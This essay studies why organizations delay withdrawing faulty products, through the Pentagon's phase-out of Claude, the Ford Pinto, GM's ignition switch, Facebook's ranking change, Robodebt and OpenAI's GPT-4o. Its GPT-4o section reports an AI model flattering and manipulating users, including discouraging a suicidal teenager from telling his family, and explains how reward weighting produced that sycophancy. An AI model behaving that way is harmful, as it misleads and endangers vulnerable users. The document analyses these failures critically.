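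On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products. The military contract at issue was worth up to $200 million, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Trump gave the military six months to phase out Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was a priority to keep troops from losing important tools during major combat operations.

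Resource dependence theory predicts quite well who cut ties with Anthropic first. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on X that military contractors could not do business with the company. Although Anthropic replied that he lacked the authority to restrict them in this way, some contractors began cutting ties within days because they depended much more on the Pentagon than on Claude. The military itself kept using the model. Sources told the Washington Post, whose report McNamee summarized, that Claude remained a key part of the US campaign in Iran. It was built into Maven, a Palantir software system that helps select and rank targets, and the military would keep using Claude until a replacement was ready.

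Some parts of the military complied sooner than others. By March 20, a Marine Corps colonel had told Rozouvan and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part of Maven*, that the Corps would not be using Claude in that system. The Pentagon's chief information officer had ordered the removal of Anthropic's products across the department within 180 days of March 6, or by September 2, according to the appeals court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On September 10, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the move off Anthropic's models on classified systems was about 90 percent complete, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

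#### Reluctance or ordinary delay

There is little evidence that military users resisted the order. One unnamed official told Vincent that they paid for Claude privately and did in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. The official's complaint was mainly about features the government's platform lacked, such as the ability to build agents, rather than about losing Claude itself. Michael, who had an interest in describing the change as a success, said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better.

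Practical obstacles explain at least part of the delay. Scientific American reported that staff have to separately disconnect each system that uses Claude, and that any replacement needs security approval before it can handle classified material. Even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon can take months. Operators who know where Claude goes wrong also have to learn the different mistakes its replacement makes. These delays look more like the cascades that Hannan and colleagues modeled, where one change forces repairs in unit after unit, and they can happen without anyone defending Claude.

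Rival suppliers had the opposite interest. Stone (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that small defense AI companies were soon taking calls from generals and investors. A customer's other suppliers can support withdrawal as a group, which an account of resistance alone would leave out.

#### What the courts decided

The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. The dates of the early rulings come from a court filing by Anthropic (2026) and the case history in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

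| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Northern California | Federal appeals court, District of Columbia |
| Early ruling | Blocked temporarily on March 26 | Left in force on April 8 |
| Main ruling | Struck down on August 27 | Upheld on September 25, by two votes to one |
| Next step | Government had appealed the early ruling | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13 |

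The California judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation," according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026). The appeals court majority, ruling under the other law, held that the department had good grounds to treat Claude's continued use in its systems as a risk.

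In April, the appeals court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. On that basis, it let the removal go ahead while the case continued. Anthropic had pointed out that the Pentagon contradicted itself by calling Claude a risk while requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months. Any phase-out spares customers a sudden loss, but if the model is dangerous, the danger remains for the users who rely on the model most.

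*Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that by October 13, Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, had said the replacement was already complete and had no operational impact. Palantir sells the system concerned, so it was unlikely to publicize a difficult transition. Even by Sankar's account, the Pentagon needed about seven months to make the change under orders from the president. The export-control order of June 2026 brought a much faster stop.

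Michael thought the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whoever supplied it, and wanted it to use several in future. Pfeffer and Salancik would recommend the same to any organization that depends too much on one supplier. A customer with a second model already approved and running suffers less when a developer withdraws the first, so it has less reason to object. But it can also move its spending to the other supplier immediately, which gives the developer more reason to fear losing its business.

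## Interest or failure to see the fault: four products that stayed in use

According to the perception view, a faulty product can stay in use without anyone defending it, because nobody in charge recognizes the fault. Dennis Gioia, who coordinated recalls at the Ford Motor Company from 1973 to 1975, twice voted against recommending a recall of the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire in a rear-end collision. In *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics*, an essay first published in 1992, Gioia (2013) attributed these votes to mental routines that kept the case from standing out.

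### How a fault can look ordinary

Gioia had joined Ford as a critic of business who hoped to change it from within, and he took the recall job very seriously. He inherited about 100 active recall campaigns, more than half of them about safety, along with many files on cars that might need a recall.

To get through the work, Gioia relied on what psychologists call a script, a stored routine for interpreting a familiar situation and acting on it without much thought. He treated a file as a problem if it contained many reports or a cause he could trace directly. Reports of Pintos "lighting up," as one field representative put it, were few and had no obvious cause, so he dismissed them along with hundreds of others. He filed one report without marking it as special, though it came with detailed photographs of a burned-out Pinto in which several people had died.

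Strong feeling might have interrupted the routine, but Gioia had learned to suppress it. In his first months he sometimes woke at night wondering what he had missed, but this soon faded. Then he saw the burned wreck of a Pinto at a Ford depot and put the case up for review. His colleagues, who had not seen the wreck, wondered why he had raised it. Everyone, including Gioia, voted against a recall.

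He owned a Pinto the whole time and sold it to his sister, which is good evidence that he did not privately believe it was a firetrap. But he wrote this account almost twenty years later, and he acknowledged that readers might find it self-serving.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related process, the normalization of deviance, in which people notice a departure from a standard but gradually stop regarding it as one. She studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had expected the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets to survive flights undamaged. When they found damage after safe early flights, they analyzed it and accepted it as a tolerable risk. Slightly worse damage on a later flight was then only a small step beyond what they had accepted. This can happen without anyone knowingly trading safety for profit, because at each step people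 are following the rules as they understand them. An AI developer that compares each new model only with the previous one could drift in the same way.

Interest and failure to see a fault should lead to different behavior once people are shown evidence of it. Those who merely missed the fault should act soon afterward, while those with a stake in the product are more likely to dispute the evidence, keep it from others or ask for more study.

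### The Pinto: some engineers knew before the recall office did

Ford took the Pinto from conception to production in about 25 months, when the industry average was 43, and set limits of $2,000 on its price and 2,000 pounds on its weight. Ford was already well into making the production tools when crash tests showed that the fuel tank often ruptured in rear impacts at about 31 miles an hour. Eight of the 11 test cars had potentially catastrophic ruptures, and the other three had been modified to protect the tank. One possible change would have cost $11 a car, but according to Gioia, Ford was reluctant to make it because of the price and weight limits, and because people in the industry believed that small cars were unsafe anyway and that safety didn't sell.

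Gioia's office did not know about the crash tests when it first voted against a recall. When it learned of them, it reopened the case and compared the Pinto with rival small cars. It concluded that the Pinto was "merely the worst of a bad lot," because its tank ruptured at speeds not much lower than its competitors' tanks did. It voted against a recall again, although it now had stronger evidence that people would die.

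The first vote supports the perception view well, but the second supports it less because the group by then had the crash results. Gioia doesn't report that anyone at the meeting hid anything. But the group was judging the car against its rivals, and by that standard no company would recall a product for a fault that the whole industry shared. This is close to what Vaughan described. The Pinto was also one of the few Ford models suited to the oil crisis, and the company was about to lay people off. Gioia did not remember being overtly influenced by this, though a subtle influence would be hard to remember.

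The most famous evidence of Ford's motives, a company memo, is weaker than it looks. The memo compared the $137 million cost of fixing fuel tanks with a $49.5 million benefit from preventing 180 deaths, 180 burn injuries and 2,100 burned cars. It valued each death at $200,000, a figure from the US road safety regulator. Gioia presents the memo as Ford's justification for leaving the tank alone, but it covers 12.5 million cars and trucks, far more than the number of Pintos Ford ever made. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz argued in 1991 that Ford had prepared the memo for the regulator, about fuel leaks in rollovers, and that it played no part in the Pinto's design.

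People also dispute how dangerous the Pinto was. Schwartz found that its overall death rate was ordinary for a small car of the time, though its record in rear-end fires was somewhat worse. The regulator formally determined in 1978 that the car was defective. An Indiana jury later acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over the deaths of three teenagers in a Pinto fire.

Ford recalled the 1971 to 1976 models in the summer of 1978, after hostile press coverage, a federal investigation and a jury award of $125 million to a burn victim. The courts later cut the award to $6.6 million. The 1977 models already had a fix because a new federal standard had taken effect.

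### General Motors: a safety fault classed as an inconvenience

On January 31, 2014, General Motors decided to recall cars whose ignition switch could slip out of the running position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. The defect affected about 2.6 million Chevrolet Cobalts and other small cars. By June GM had linked it to at least 13 deaths, and the company's compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124.

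GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His team interviewed more than 230 people and found 11 years of incompetence and neglect, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM’s fatal ignition switch flaws*.

Valukas explained in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) that much of the delay came from how engineers had classified the fault. They knew early on that the switch slipped, but they treated the resulting stalls as a matter of customer convenience because a driver could still steer and brake. They didn't realize that the airbags failed too. Because GM saw the fault as a convenience problem, it considered several remedies in 2005 and dropped them as too expensive. A better switch would have cost less than a dollar more per car (members of Congress later put the figure at 57 cents). One committee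 that reviewed the switch included engineers who worked on different parts of the vehicle, so that someone would notice if a fault in one part affected another, but none of them connected the switch to the airbags.

In 2007, two outside investigations concluded that the switch had slipped before a fatal crash and disabled the airbags, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). Keith Young, a Wisconsin state trooper, led one of them and found five complaints to regulators about Cobalts stalling, as well as a 2006 bulletin from GM to its dealers about the switch. A team from Indiana University conducted the other. GM had an electronic copy of Young's report in its files that year, but no engineer investigating the switch reported seeing it until 2014.

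Self-interest alone does not easily explain this. GM's engineers gained little from a bad switch, and they all had access to the evidence Young used.

One action does look like concealment. In 2006 the engineer responsible for the switch approved a stronger version but left the part number unchanged, so colleagues comparing older and newer cars had no sign that the switch was different. In 2013 an expert working for the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt compared switches from different years and discovered the change. GM did not decide on the recall until January 2014.

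Valukas nonetheless found no evidence of a deliberate cover-up, and GM dismissed 15 employees, according to *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) from NAFUSA, an association of former US attorneys. Valukas wrote that the switch "passed through an astonishing number of committees" and that he could not determine who had made the decisions. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that some of GM's lawyers were warned that the company might be liable for punitive damages and failed to act. GM's chairman said that the chief executive, Mary Barra, and two other senior executives learned of the safety problem only after the recall decision, according to DBusiness' *GM Receives ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Report*. If so, the people with the most authority could not have weighed the fault against profit, though they were responsible for how problems were reported within the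 company.

The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, rejected this account in a letter to Valukas. It argued that he had left out material showing that GM's top managers considered stalling a safety defect, and that his report amounted to a defense against criminal charges. Its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* added that GM itself had reported 2,004 death and injury claims involving the recalled vehicles to the regulator, and that Valukas had not investigated why GM chose the weaker switch in 2001. The 2,004 claims do not show how many deaths or injuries the switch caused. The objection about stalling is more serious. If senior managers knew that stalling was dangerous, GM may have called it an inconvenience to avoid paying for a recall. GM was also paying Valukas to judge its conduct, and his firm had worked for the company before.

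### Facebook: when a fix threatened the company's main measure

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, changed how the company ranked posts in its News Feed to encourage "meaningful social interactions," or MSI, between friends and family. He said the change would improve users' well-being, and he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. Company documents also gave a commercial reason. Comments, likes and reshares had been falling, and staff feared that people would eventually leave, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article based on those documents (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021).

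Facebook measured success with points. A like earned one point, a simple reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30, with multipliers that depended on how well the people knew each other. Before multipliers, a post with 10 likes and 20 significant comments would earn 610 points, even if the commenters were all insulting one another, while a post with 100 likes and no comments would earn 100.

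Facebook had evidence of problems within months of the change. Surveys in the summer of 2018 found that many users thought their feeds had become worse. That fall Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a Facebook official that the most divisive posts were doing best. Peretti had a stake in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen, but Facebook's own data scientists also concluded that the change was having unhealthy effects on politics and news. In April 2019 company researchers reported that one Polish party estimated it had gone from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80 percent negative because of the change.

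In the same month, a data scientist proposed limiting posts that had spread through long chains of reshares. A year later, Facebook removed one of the boosts for such posts, but only for civic and health information. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the fix. According to her summary of the meeting, he was open to testing it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook announced a broader reduction for political content about sixteen months later, in August 2021.

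By April 2020 Zuckerberg had heard what the fault was and had a partial remedy that staff had tested. He made a wider rollout conditional on its effect on the measure that the ranking change had been meant to raise. This is strong evidence that interest, rather than failure to see the fault, drove the decision at the top of the company. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, offered a milder explanation, that any ranking system has side effects and a dedicated team works to reduce them.

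Staff lower down may have had money at stake. Frances Haugen, the former employee who gave the documents to Congress, said that if someone hurt MSI, "a bunch of people aren't going to get their bonuses" (The Nation Thailand, *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen tells lawmakers that meaningful reform is necessary*). Zuckerberg has disputed such accounts of how the company rewards its staff. Jason Sattizahn, who led safety research on Facebook's Marketplace, later testified that product teams there refused simple protections because they feared losing engagement, which largely determined their success and bonuses (*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, 2025). Both witnesses had left the company as critics, but they worked on different products, which makes their agreement more persuasive.

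Facebook probably did not see the fault when it made the original change. Haugen told the UK Parliament that Facebook "never set out to prioritise polarising and divisive content." James Barnes, another former employee, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become so complex that the company did not understand how the change might backfire. As evidence of the fault accumulated, however, Facebook chose to keep the change.

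The company may also have overestimated how much user activity it would lose by fixing its ranking. When it finally stopped giving any weight to the "angry" reaction, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity did not fall, according to Nieman Lab (2021). This resembles the sales forecasts that exaggerate how many customers a retirement will drive away. However, "angry" was the least used reaction, and the Cato Institute pointed out that people chose "love" 25 to 30 times as often. The result is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the company gave less weight to comments or reshares, which mattered much more to the ranking.

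### Robodebt: savings that were already in the budget

Robodebt was an automated scheme through which the Australian government tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It began with pilots in 2015 and compared the income employers had reported to the tax office with the income recipients had reported to the Department of Human Services. If a recipient did not explain a discrepancy, the system usually spread the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment and assumed the person had earned the same amount every fortnight. By law, entitlement depended on what people actually earned in each fortnight.

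Suppose someone earns $1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. The employer reports $13,000 without exact dates, so the system assumes $500 in each of 26 fortnights. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned, the person appears to have been overpaid $250 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The person owes nothing, but the government demands $3,250 plus a 10 percent penalty.

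Lawyers at a second department, Social Services, warned in late 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. In February 2015 Human Services gave ministers a briefing that mentioned the need for new legislation. By March 3 officials had written a Cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was needed. The May budget included an expected $1.7 billion over five years from a package of measures, mostly from this one. A Royal Commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, reconstructed these events, and the overview appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

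Once Robodebt's savings were in the budget, ending the scheme would have meant finding the money elsewhere or admitting that it did not exist. This kind of financial dependence took years to develop at the Shoreham nuclear plant, but Robodebt had it before the department sent the first automated notice.

Only about 40 percent of people in the pilots made contact, a clear warning to officials that about 60 percent of the planned reviews were likely to produce debts from averaging, and that those debts would probably be wrong. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, decision makers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the amount saved, and the 2016 briefings to the minister left out staff concerns. That September the department began sending about 20,000 notices a week. By January 27, 2017, it had raised debts from averaging against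 99,404 people, 76 percent of those it had reviewed through the online system.

By then, newspapers had reported many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts, and that one young man had killed himself. The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at this point. Instead, ministers attacked the scheme's critics, and Social Services obtained a new legal opinion from one of its own lawyers, which defended averaging as a last resort but cited no law.

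Officials gave this opinion to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme, but at first withheld the one from 2014. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, they handed it over and falsely said that Human Services had since changed the process. The Ombudsman did not question the lawfulness of averaging in the April 2017 report, and ministers cited that report for years as proof that the scheme was sound. Some later defenders of Robodebt may therefore have been sincere, because others had hidden the fault from them.

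The department kept the scheme running despite further warnings. Members of the tribunal that heard appeals repeatedly ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected only those cases, and the tribunal did not publish its decisions, which helped the scheme continue. In August 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, sent a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but nobody asked for a final version.

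Two lawsuits led to the end of the scheme. The government needed advice from the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, to defend them, and the Solicitor-General found in September 2019 that averaging could not establish a debt without further evidence. In November the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaging. It later agreed to repay $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel debts of $1.751 billion.

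#### Who believed what

The Royal Commission found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved in 2015 believed the proposal no longer required averaging or new legislation. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in 2026 on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It cleared four but found that two officials, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (*Operation Myrtleford executive summary*).

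Withnell knew that averaging would be central to the scheme and deliberately misled two Social Services officials about it. But the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) also accepts that colleagues may have persuaded Withnell by late February 2015 that the scheme needed no new legislation. So someone can conceal a feature of a product while sincerely believing it is lawful. Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, partly by leaving the 2014 legal advice out of a response. The Commission did not refer either of them for prosecution because a criminal court could not use key parts of what they had told investigators.

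The agency also cleared Scott Morrison, who approved the proposal as social services minister and later became prime minister. According to SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, the agency blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to realize that the advice was misleading. Morrison's *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026) describes this as a rejection of the Royal Commission's allegation that he had misled Cabinet. Two official inquiries with much of the same evidence thus disagreed about whether the minister had failed to see the fault or ignored it.

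### Experiments on the decision to recall

*The decision to recall* (Ball, Shah and Donohue, 2018) tested how changing one circumstance affects managers' decisions, which historical cases don't show. The experiment involved 167 managers at a large medical-device company and was repeated with 614 people recruited online. Participants were less likely to recall a defective device if a physician could detect the defect before using it, and more likely to recall it if they understood the root cause.

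A second experiment, with 372 people recruited online, examined the reasons. When physicians could detect the defect, participants changed their estimates of both the harm to patients and the cost of a recall, and the estimate of harm had more influence on their decisions. This is some evidence against a simple version of the incentive view, in which managers think mainly of the company's money, but it is weak because the participants had no bonus or career at stake.

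The effect of understanding the cause is more worrying. A recall is easier to plan when the company knows the cause, because it can tell which units to collect and how to repair them. Ball and colleagues found that perceived cost explained part of this effect. But a defect harms patients just as much when nobody understands it. Gioia also waited for a cause he could trace. AI developers often cannot say why a model behaves as it does, so managers who think this way would be slow to withdraw a model in the cases their engineers understand least.

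Managers' judgment matters a great deal for medical devices because companies start nearly all recalls voluntarily, as Ball explained in The Conversation. (The legal power to order a recall is one of the arrangements that might make withdrawal easier.)

Companies are also sometimes too quick to recall products. *Product Recall Decisions in Medical Device Supply Chains* (2018) examined many actual recall decisions and found that some firms missed the signals and acted late, while others overreacted. Overreaction was more likely when users had reported very severe harm, according to Medical Xpress (2018). Attachment to a product would, on its own, lead mostly to delay, so errors in both directions suggest that managers also misread the evidence. However, a firm that fears lawsuits also has an interest in recalling too much.

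### What the four cases support

| Case | Who knew, and when | Who stood to lose from acting | What forced the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto | Ford engineers before sales began; the recall office some years later | Managers with cost and weight targets; a company short of small cars | Press coverage, a federal investigation and a jury award |
| GM ignition switch | Engineers knew early that it slipped; outsiders linked it to airbags in 2007 | Budget holders; the engineer who had approved the switch | A lawsuit in which an expert compared switches |
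| Facebook's ranking | Data scientists from 2018; Zuckerberg by April 2020 at the latest | Teams with engagement goals; Zuckerberg | User surveys and public criticism, which brought a partial change |
| Robodebt | Government lawyers in 2014; much of the public by early 2017 | Ministers and officials who had promised savings | Two lawsuits and the Solicitor-General's advice |

Robodebt is the clearest evidence for interest, because officials hid legal advice from the body that was checking their work. Facebook's refusal in 2020 to extend a fix also suggests interest, though the original ranking change does not. The GM case and Gioia's first vote on the Pinto are the best evidence for failure to see the fault. In both, people who could have acted had relevant reports in their files and did not understand what they meant.

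The two explanations often can't be separated, because people with an interest influence what an organization measures and even which words its staff use. Ford's legal office made staff write "condition" instead of "problem," including in service bulletins, because "problem" suggested that the company was at fault. Valukas found that GM trained employees to make similar substitutions decades later. Such a rule serves a lawyer who wants to limit liability, but an engineer who reads a hundred reports about "conditions" may sincerely fail to see a danger. Robodebt's managers could likewise see how much money the scheme was recovering far more easily than how many of the debts were wrong. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree, before it released the GPT-4o update that it rolled back in April 2025.

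This limits what a company gains by bringing in a new decision maker, even though that helped in the experiments on failing product launches. Even with no stake in the product, a newcomer who sees only sales, usage and the tests that the product team selected may miss the same faults. The company would also have to let someone outside the team decide what to measure.

In three of the four cases the change followed pressure from courts, regulators or the press, and even Facebook acted only after public criticism. The four cases are a biased sample, so they don't show that organizations never correct themselves. Investigators and journalists study failures that lasted long enough to hurt many people, and they rarely look into faults that a company finds and fixes quickly.

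The available accounts also depend on who produced them. GM commissioned the Valukas report, the documents about Facebook came from a critic of the company, and a government of the opposing party set up the Royal Commission on Robodebt.

Hindsight also makes these decisions hard to judge. Suppose a recall office has 200 files with a few reports in each, and four of the products have a deadly defect. A reviewer who closes every file is right 196 times, but investigators will later look only at the other four. The reviewer may still have required too much evidence before acting. To judge that, someone would have to check whether the four files looked different from the other 196 at the time.

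## GPT-4o: release, partial rollback, restoration and retirement

OpenAI's GPT-4o is the best-documented case of an AI developer deciding what to do about a popular model with a known fault, in this case sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model more sycophantic, then went back to an earlier version that was also too flattering. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August, restored it for paying users within days, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

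Much of what is known about events inside OpenAI comes from journalists. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. The Wall Street Journal also relied on unnamed insiders. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, and the Journal's owner licenses content to the company.

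### How return rates became a measure of success

GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024 and remained so for 451 days, the longest run of any model since the original, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). In early 2023, OpenAI had hired a measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, told the Times that this was controversial. Researchers had judged their work by how impressive it was, and some asked why it mattered whether people used it.

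By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for OpenAI. The company's spokesperson defended it by saying that people return to something useful. People also return to something that flatters them, and the return rate doesn't show which reason brought them back.

Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, reported for the Journal that staff could see GPT-4o's contribution to daily user numbers on internal dashboards, and that the company touted it in town-hall meetings and on Slack. Low (2025) reposted the text in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. Figures like these can unintentionally create support for a model inside the company. When a team's model raises the count, all its colleagues can see the achievement, and a proposal to make the model less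 engaging threatens it. Neither newspaper reported that anyone's bonus depended on the figures.

A usage test also detects gains much more easily than rare harms. Suppose OpenAI gives a new version to 100,000 people and keeps another 100,000 on the old one. If daily returns rise from 50 to 51 percent, 1,000 more people come back, far more than chance would explain. Now suppose that 70 people in each group would show signs of psychosis or mania anyway, and that the new version adds seven. Two groups of that size often differ by a dozen through chance alone, so the test would miss the harm even if somebody were counting. Among 800 million users, the same increase would affect 56,000 people. (The starting rate of 70 is OpenAI's own later estimate, 0.07 percent of users.)

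### The April 2025 update

OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's responses and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Combined with other changes, this weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

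An invented example shows how a change in weights can do this. An honest response scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 10 percent of the total, the honest response scores higher, 0.76 to 0.63. If they make up 40 percent, the flattering one scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64.

OpenAI had already relied a good deal on users' preferences to train GPT-4o. ChatGPT showed people pairs of responses millions of times a day and recorded which they preferred. Schechner and colleagues found that early versions trained heavily on these choices hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers. One person who worked on the model described the effect on daily users as a "'wow' bump." Some staff had warned that relying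 too much on these signals could make the model unsafe.

For the April update, engineers made many candidate versions and picked a handful that did best on intelligence and safety tests. They tried these on a small number of users. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of one version, called HH internally, and were more likely to come back daily when using it.

HH still had to pass what OpenAI calls a vibe check, in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. The Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, ran the check and thought HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees told the Times that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

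OpenAI gives a milder account. It acknowledges that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but says that nobody explicitly flagged it in hands-on testing of this update, and that some testers said only that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. The difference matters for the incentive and perception views because executives overrode a specific warning if Model Behavior named the problem before launch, but had much less to weigh against good test results if the team expressed only vague unease. The dates of the messages in the Slack channel would probably show which happened.

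According to both accounts, OpenAI launched HH because the users who had tried it liked it. The company later called this "the wrong call." It had no test for sycophancy that could have backed up the testers' impressions, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users rather than users the model might flatter.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. Users complained right away. When one asked about opening a café that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential." By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

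Within days of seeing the fault, OpenAI withdrew its default model from a product that hundreds of millions of people used. This was about as easy as a rollback gets, because HH was only days old, like the o4-mini version that OpenAI rolled back that June, and the most vocal users wanted it gone.

### Why OpenAI kept the March version

The version OpenAI restored, called GG internally, dated from late March and was also too flattering. Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged on X that "the last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o "too sycophant-y and annoying." But GG had improved GPT-4o's performance in mathematics, science and coding, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to lose those gains by restoring an even earlier version. In its May 2 explanation, OpenAI described the restored version as having "more balanced responses" and did not mention this trade-off.

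OpenAI had defensible reasons for keeping GG. Returning to an older version would have made ChatGPT worse at schoolwork and programming for everyone, and in late April most people saw sycophancy as embarrassing rather than dangerous. OpenAI could also hope to fix the flattery while keeping the rest of the model's behavior. But GPT-4o remained the default for another hundred days, and most of the known harm came to light then or soon after.

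The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. After his parents sued in August, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

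#### What the company could see at the time

OpenAI had early signs of this danger in March 2025, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into the emails. But the team that investigated misuse was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of distress.

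The same month, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published research on how ChatGPT affected people emotionally, based on a survey of more than 4,000 users and a month-long study of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this doesn't show that heavy use caused them. The safety researchers considered reminding users to take breaks during very long sessions. According to *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, MIT Media Lab's copy of the Times article, they weren't sure how hard to press the product team for these reminders. Some colleagues considered the study too small, and the idea lapsed for months.

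The break reminder is a small example of how usage targets can block a change without anyone opposing it. It would have shortened the heaviest users' sessions, and the researchers may have anticipated the product team's response before asking. It is equally possible that the doubts about the study were sincere.

Others at OpenAI had worried about emotional dependence years earlier. In 2020 many users of Replika, a companion app built on OpenAI's technology, fell in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how the technology handled questions about suicide and eating disorders and found it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger told the Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

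In the spring, after the problem became public, OpenAI declared a "code orange" over sycophancy and assigned people and additional resources to the work. When Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, presented his team's plans in June, employees came up to him at lunch to say how much the plans mattered. Some described the difficulties of their own relatives and friends. Any account of internal interests should include these employees' interest in fixing the model.

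### Replacement by GPT-5 and a swift reversal

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. GPT-5 was less effusive than GPT-4o and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media, later compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

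Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* called the response the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history. Within a week the company had restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had "screwed some things up" in the rollout. It had assumed that nearly everyone would welcome a better model and had not considered how attached some people were to the old one. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* observed that AI companies had mostly thought of new models in terms of test scores, not as disruptive replacements for something people relied on for work or companionship.

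Altman also said that he felt "not an ounce" of grief over GPT-4o and that very few users had such relationships with a model. He reported that API revenue roughly doubled in the 48 hours after GPT-5 came out. That money comes from software developers, so it doesn't show whether chat subscribers were canceling. OpenAI later said it reversed course because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas, and because they preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

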